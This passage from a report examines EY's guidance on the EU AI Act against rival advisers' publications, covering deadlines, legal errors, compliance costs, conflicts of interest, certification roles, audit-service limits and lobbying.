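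But official guidance can also come too late to be much use. The Commission published its guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*), thirteen days before the duties began to apply. Lewis Silkin argues that even eighteen months is short for auditing systems, setting up risk management and writing technical documentation. The firm adds that a provider relying on an exception must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market.

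EY's advice is right for some tasks and premature for others. The bank should already have dealt with its chatbot and begun training staff. The inventory and the analysis of roles don't depend on standards, so the bank has no reason to delay them. It can also start on data quality, logging and human oversight for the credit model, because these requirements have changed little since the 2021 draft. The conformity assessment and the final technical documentation could wait until well into 2027, when standards may be available. The bank would still need to set a latest starting date for both, because the December 2027 deadline applies whether or not the standards are ready.

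## How does EY's guidance fit the market for AI Act advice?

EY's general advice on the AI Act is close to what its competitors publish. The firms' publications differ more in how much law they cover and how current they are, and EY's are somewhere in the middle on both. Like most of its competitors, EY publishes its overview for free and charges for follow-up work.

### Who sells help with the Act

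The Big Four (EY, Deloitte, PwC and KPMG) sell services ranging from staff training to assurance reports. Strategy consultancies such as McKinsey advise on governance and on how AI fits into a business. Law firms interpret the Act and rewrite contracts. Testing and certification companies examine the AI systems, and software vendors such as OneTrust sell tools for keeping an inventory of them.

These categories overlap in practice. EY has lawyers in some countries and a compliance platform in China. The *EU AI Act Compliance & Assurance Services* page of SGS, a Swiss testing company, lists gap analysis and training as well as technical tests. SGS's testers check, for instance, whether users can trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, whether a model leaks personal data and whether it performs worse for some groups of people. Bureau Veritas, another testing company, developed its AI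 Act audit with Amazon Web Services, itself a large seller of AI services.

### What competitors publish

McKinsey's *What the draft European Union AI regulations mean for business*, on the 2021 draft, is the oldest of five comparable texts. Deloitte's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act Deep Dive* appeared in mid-2024, shortly before EY's second global paper. *EU AI Act compliance* (McDonough, 2025), written for PwC Ireland, covers only the AI literacy duty. The other two are *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, and a page by KPMG in Ireland (2026).

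| Text | Recommended steps | Legal detail | High-risk deadlines | Offer to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2021 | Inventory, conformity assessments, governance | Moderate, on the draft | None yet | Links to its analytics practice and job openings |
| Deloitte, mid-2024 | Inventory, classification, roles | High, with tables for both high-risk annexes | Original | Page of authors |
| EY, July 2024 | Inventory, classification, roles, other risks, governance | High, with some errors | Original | Page of contacts |
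| McDonough (PwC), February 2025 | Train staff, tailor the training, keep going | One article only | Not covered | Literacy training |
| Orrick, November 2025 | Inventory, roles, scope, classification, contracts, governance | High, with quoted definitions | Original | Contact with the authors |
| KPMG, summer 2026 | Inventory, classification, ownership, controls, documentation | Low | None given | Section on how KPMG can help |

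A company that swapped EY's five steps for KPMG's would do much the same work. McKinsey was already recommending an inventory and a governance system in 2021. A company therefore has no reason to choose an adviser because of this part of the advice.

Orrick's advice differs usefully from EY's in the details. It puts roles before risk levels, which suits a company that both buys and builds AI systems. It also includes a step on contracts, which EY's list lacks. Buyer and seller should agree how far the buyer may modify or fine-tune a system before legal responsibility moves to the buyer. The bank in the earlier example would want this in writing before it changed its CV-ranking tool.

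Deloitte includes two points that EY's 2024 paper leaves out: a system in a sensitive area is always high-risk if it profiles people, and a provider relying on an exception must register the system. It also identifies the product groups, such as cars and aircraft, to which the Act applies differently. But Deloitte also makes mistakes, such as writing that the chatbot rules give users the option of being redirected to a human. The Act only requires that people know they are dealing with a machine. EY makes a similar mistake about consent for emotion recognition.

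McDonough covers AI literacy, which the EY paper omits, and separates basic training for everyone from training for particular jobs. But the article uses important terms loosely when it describes a company's workforce as "providers and deployers". Under the Act, those are normally the companies themselves, and their staff need the training.

KPMG's page covers the least law but makes two good practical points, both drawn from the Commission's draft guidelines. A company should classify each use of a system separately, and it can't escape the high-risk category just by having a person sign off the result. McKinsey says more than EY about who should do the work. It recommends a committee with members from legal, technology and cybersecurity, plus periodic outside audits. But it misleadingly describes conformity assessments as "algorithmic impact assessments", when they check a system against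 the Act's requirements rather than study its effects in general.

Article numbers make an adviser's account of the AI Act easier to check. Orrick and McDonough give a few, while Deloitte mostly refers to the annexes. KPMG and McKinsey give none, and EY gives none on its Swiss readiness page.

None of the five gives the postponed high-risk deadlines. Orrick published its steps nine days before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and later covered the changes in a separate article. KPMG may also have written too early to include the final law. SGS does give the new dates, but like EY Bulgaria, it still lists machinery among the products that must comply with the Act by August 2028. Advisers tend to publish something new when the law changes and leave the old text online, so clients need to check the date of any firm's guidance.

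EY's network has some value because its national firms write for specific readers, such as Swiss banks or Chinese carmakers. A carmaker will learn more from the Chinese article than from another general summary. The other big networks also have national firms, so this is more an advantage over Orrick or McKinsey than over Deloitte.

### From free guidance to paid work

EY's readiness page combines guidance with an offer of advice. It explains the coming law, warns about fines and recommends that firms prepare "with a professional AI Act readiness assessment". It then describes EY's own AI Act Readiness Assessment, in which EY staff work out how far the law applies to a client's systems, judge how mature the organisation is, set priorities and examine particular systems in depth. EY gives no price, but Swiss companies can submit a request for proposal at the foot of the page.

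The assessment covers roughly the first three of EY's five steps and compares what the client has with what the law requires. A company could do much of this itself, but EY's free guidance gives little detail on the difficult parts.

Assurance is a different product, in which an outsider examines a system or organisation and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. EY made the case for it in EY's *AI assessments* (2025), a paper written with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an accountants' professional body, in collaboration with the International Federation of Accountants. It divides assessments into three types:

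- governance assessments, which examine whether a company has suitable policies, processes and people
- conformity assessments, which compare a system with laws or standards
- performance assessments, which measure qualities such as accuracy or bias.

EY suggests that business leaders consider voluntary assessments even where no law requires one, and that governments help increase the supply of qualified assessors. Both steps would enlarge a market in which EY sells. Shawn Maher, the public policy chief, who is also listed first among the contacts in the AI Act papers, co-wrote these suggestions with two leaders from EY's assurance business. EY (2026) announced new AI assurance services in April 2026 as part of a technology programme for its audits.

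A company could still use the paper to compare quotes from any supplier, including EY's rivals. EY warns that an assessment can go out of date as a model's results drift, and that words such as "fairness" mean little until someone defines them. It also recommends fixing the scope first, since testing only a system's outputs is a much smaller job than also examining its training data and safeguards.

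EY (2025) also surveyed clients in western Europe about their AI practices and readiness for the Act, and received 57 responses from 55 companies. The sample shows what some clients worry about but is too small to describe European business. When Bureau Veritas launched its audit, it claimed that 68% of companies struggle to interpret the Act and 60% lack the necessary governance. Such figures may be right, but they come from a firm that sells help with the problems it reports.

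### Prices and compliance costs

No reliable figure seems to exist for the size of the AI Act advice market. EY publishes revenue for its consulting business but doesn't separate out work on the Act. Consultancies rarely publish their fees, which depend on how many systems a client has and who built them.

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a provider about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Including verification, the provider's costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

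These estimates predate the final Act, and they assume that a careful developer would do part of the work anyway. A company starting from nothing pays much more. The study supporting the impact assessment put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The bank would probably pay less, because the Act lets financial institutions count much of their existing internal governance towards this requirement, but a software start-up selling its first hiring tool has no such governance to count.

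The European Commission warned in a text on the Omnibus that delays that leave companies without standards, guidance and assessment bodies could make compliance significantly more expensive. Some of the extra money would presumably go to advisers, since companies without official standards need someone to tell them what is likely to be enough to comply.

### The conflict of interest

A firm that sells compliance work earns more if clients think the law is urgent and complicated. EY called the postponed deadlines a signal to start preparing now, and KPMG warns that companies risk "tight timelines, increased remediation costs and heightened scrutiny" if they delay. A client that reads only this kind of advice could easily buy help too early or buy more than it needs.

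The duties and fines are real, though, and some of the work takes a long time. Advisers also have reputations to protect, especially audit firms, whose business depends on trust. A bank that paid for an unnecessary compliance programme might take its next project elsewhere.

Reputation is a fairly weak check on free guidance, though. Few readers will compare a 17-page paper with the Act, and EY repeated its mistake about consent from the 2023 paper in the 2024 one. The errors are a better test of whether EY exaggerates the law to create work. If it did, its mistakes should mostly make the law look stricter. Some do, such as the consent requirement and the treatment of cars. But EY also left out the profiling rule, the marking of AI-generated content and AI literacy, all of which would have given clients more to do. Haste and reliance on old drafts therefore seem more likely causes than an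 attempt to sell more work.

EY's commercial interest is easier to see in its recommendations than in its account of the law. Its readiness page presents a professional assessment as the natural first step, although a company with three AI systems and a competent lawyer may not need one.

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) argues that the Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors and weaken democratic oversight. This concern applies more to setting standards and assessing conformity than to writing client guides, but a large firm like EY can take part in several of these activities.

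### Limits on combining roles

Article 31 of the Act requires notified bodies, the organisations that carry out outside conformity assessments, to be independent of the provider whose system they assess and of anyone else with an economic interest in it. Their managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk systems. The article also bars activities that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. A firm therefore can't advise a provider on its high-risk system and then approve that system as its notified body.

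This rule affects only a small part of the market. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring tools normally assess their own systems, so the bank could hire EY to help with its credit model without involving a notified body.

EY owns a certification business in Amsterdam, EY CertifyPoint, which it describes as an accredited conformity assessment body founded in 2002. According to EY's *How can ISO certifications help you compete?* (2026), CertifyPoint's services cover ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The publication does not present CertifyPoint as a notified body under the AI Act. A company that needs a notified body can look for one in NANDO, the Commission's database of designated bodies.

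A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company manages AI in an organised way, but it doesn't prove that a particular system complies with the Act. SGS recommends the standard as a first step towards EN 18286, a European standard written for the quality management that the Act requires. Buyers should ask whether a certifier's accreditation covers AI management, because the field is new. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, described its approval of the certifier BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 as the first of its kind. EY's brochure mentions accreditation by several national bodies but doesn't specify which standards each accreditation covers.

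EY separates its advisory and certification roles by not letting CertifyPoint certify anything EY helped implement, according to a footnote in the brochure. CertifyPoint is a separate legal entity and gives no advice, but EY says the auditors who work with it are EY advisers with experience implementing these standards. The separation therefore applies to each project and doesn't require separate staff. EY offers both services on its Czech page, *ISO Management System Certification, Implementation, and Training*, so a client should decide early which one it wants from EY.

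SGS similarly offers both certification and "hands-on support to close compliance gaps" (*EU unveils AI omnibus*, 2026).

When EY audits a bank, insurer or listed company, EU Regulation 537/2014 restricts what else it may sell that client. EY may not take part in the client's management decisions or design the client's controls over financial information. Other services need approval from the client's audit committee, and fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If a bank paid EY an average of €3 million a year for its audits, EY could earn up to €2.1 million a year from other permitted work.

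These rules would probably allow EY to review the bank's chatbot. Work on the credit model is more likely to be a problem, because banks may also use such models to estimate loan losses in their accounts. If EY designed the model's controls, it could later have to audit figures that depended on its own work. The bank would be safer hiring a different firm for that project.

### EY's lobbying

EY also lobbies EU policymakers. LobbyFacts' *Ernst & Young Core Business Services BV*, which reproduces EY's EU Transparency Register entry as of April 2024, lists lobbying costs of €800,000 to €899,999 for the year to June 2022. EY declared eight full-time lobbyists. The entry covers the whole EY network and subjects from tax to sustainable finance, so the AI Act's share is unknown.

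The record includes 56 of EY's meetings with commissioners, their close staff or heads of department since late 2014. The AI Act is listed as a topic for two of them, one in November 2021 and the other on 27 November 2023, eleven days before the political agreement on the Act. The entries give only the topics, so they don't show what EY asked for. EY also belongs to BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope, which represent industry in Brussels.

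EY Ireland took a public position on the Act in 2024, when the Irish government asked how it should organise enforcement. Its reply is among the 62 submissions in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. EY favoured a single central authority, arguing that several regulators would compete for the same scarce specialists and might interpret the Act differently. It also asked for competitive research tax credits and more AI training. None of this would obviously increase demand for EY's compliance services, and a single regulator would probably simplify compliance for its clients.

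According to KPMG, the Irish government's 2026 bill creates a central AI Office with a coordinating role, but several authorities will supervise companies.

EY doesn't seem to have made its own submission on the Omnibus, but others in the industry did. Accountancy Europe's *EC's call for evidence on digital omnibus* (2025) supports simpler compliance and fewer duplicate reports. Forvis Mazars, a rival audit firm that helps clients with AI rules, offers evidence in *Digital Omnibus* (2025) to support the smooth application of the Act. Part of BSI's paper (2026) discusses a role for notified bodies in assessing general-purpose models, which the Act doesn't currently require.

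### Free official help

The Commission opened its AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform in October 2025. The platform has a searchable copy of the Act, answers to common questions and a compliance checker that indicates which duties may apply, based on users' answers about their system. Companies can also send questions to the Service Desk. These resources are better than any of the commercial guides for checking a specific rule. A reader who looked up Article 50 there would catch EY's mistake about consent.

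EY's paper is easier to read from start to finish, and may be a better introduction for a manager who has never heard of the Act. The official tools also depend on the user describing the system correctly. If the bank told the checker that its CV tool only sorted files, it could get the wrong answer. The Service Desk won't interview the recruiters to find out how they use the rankings, but a consultant or the bank's own staff can.
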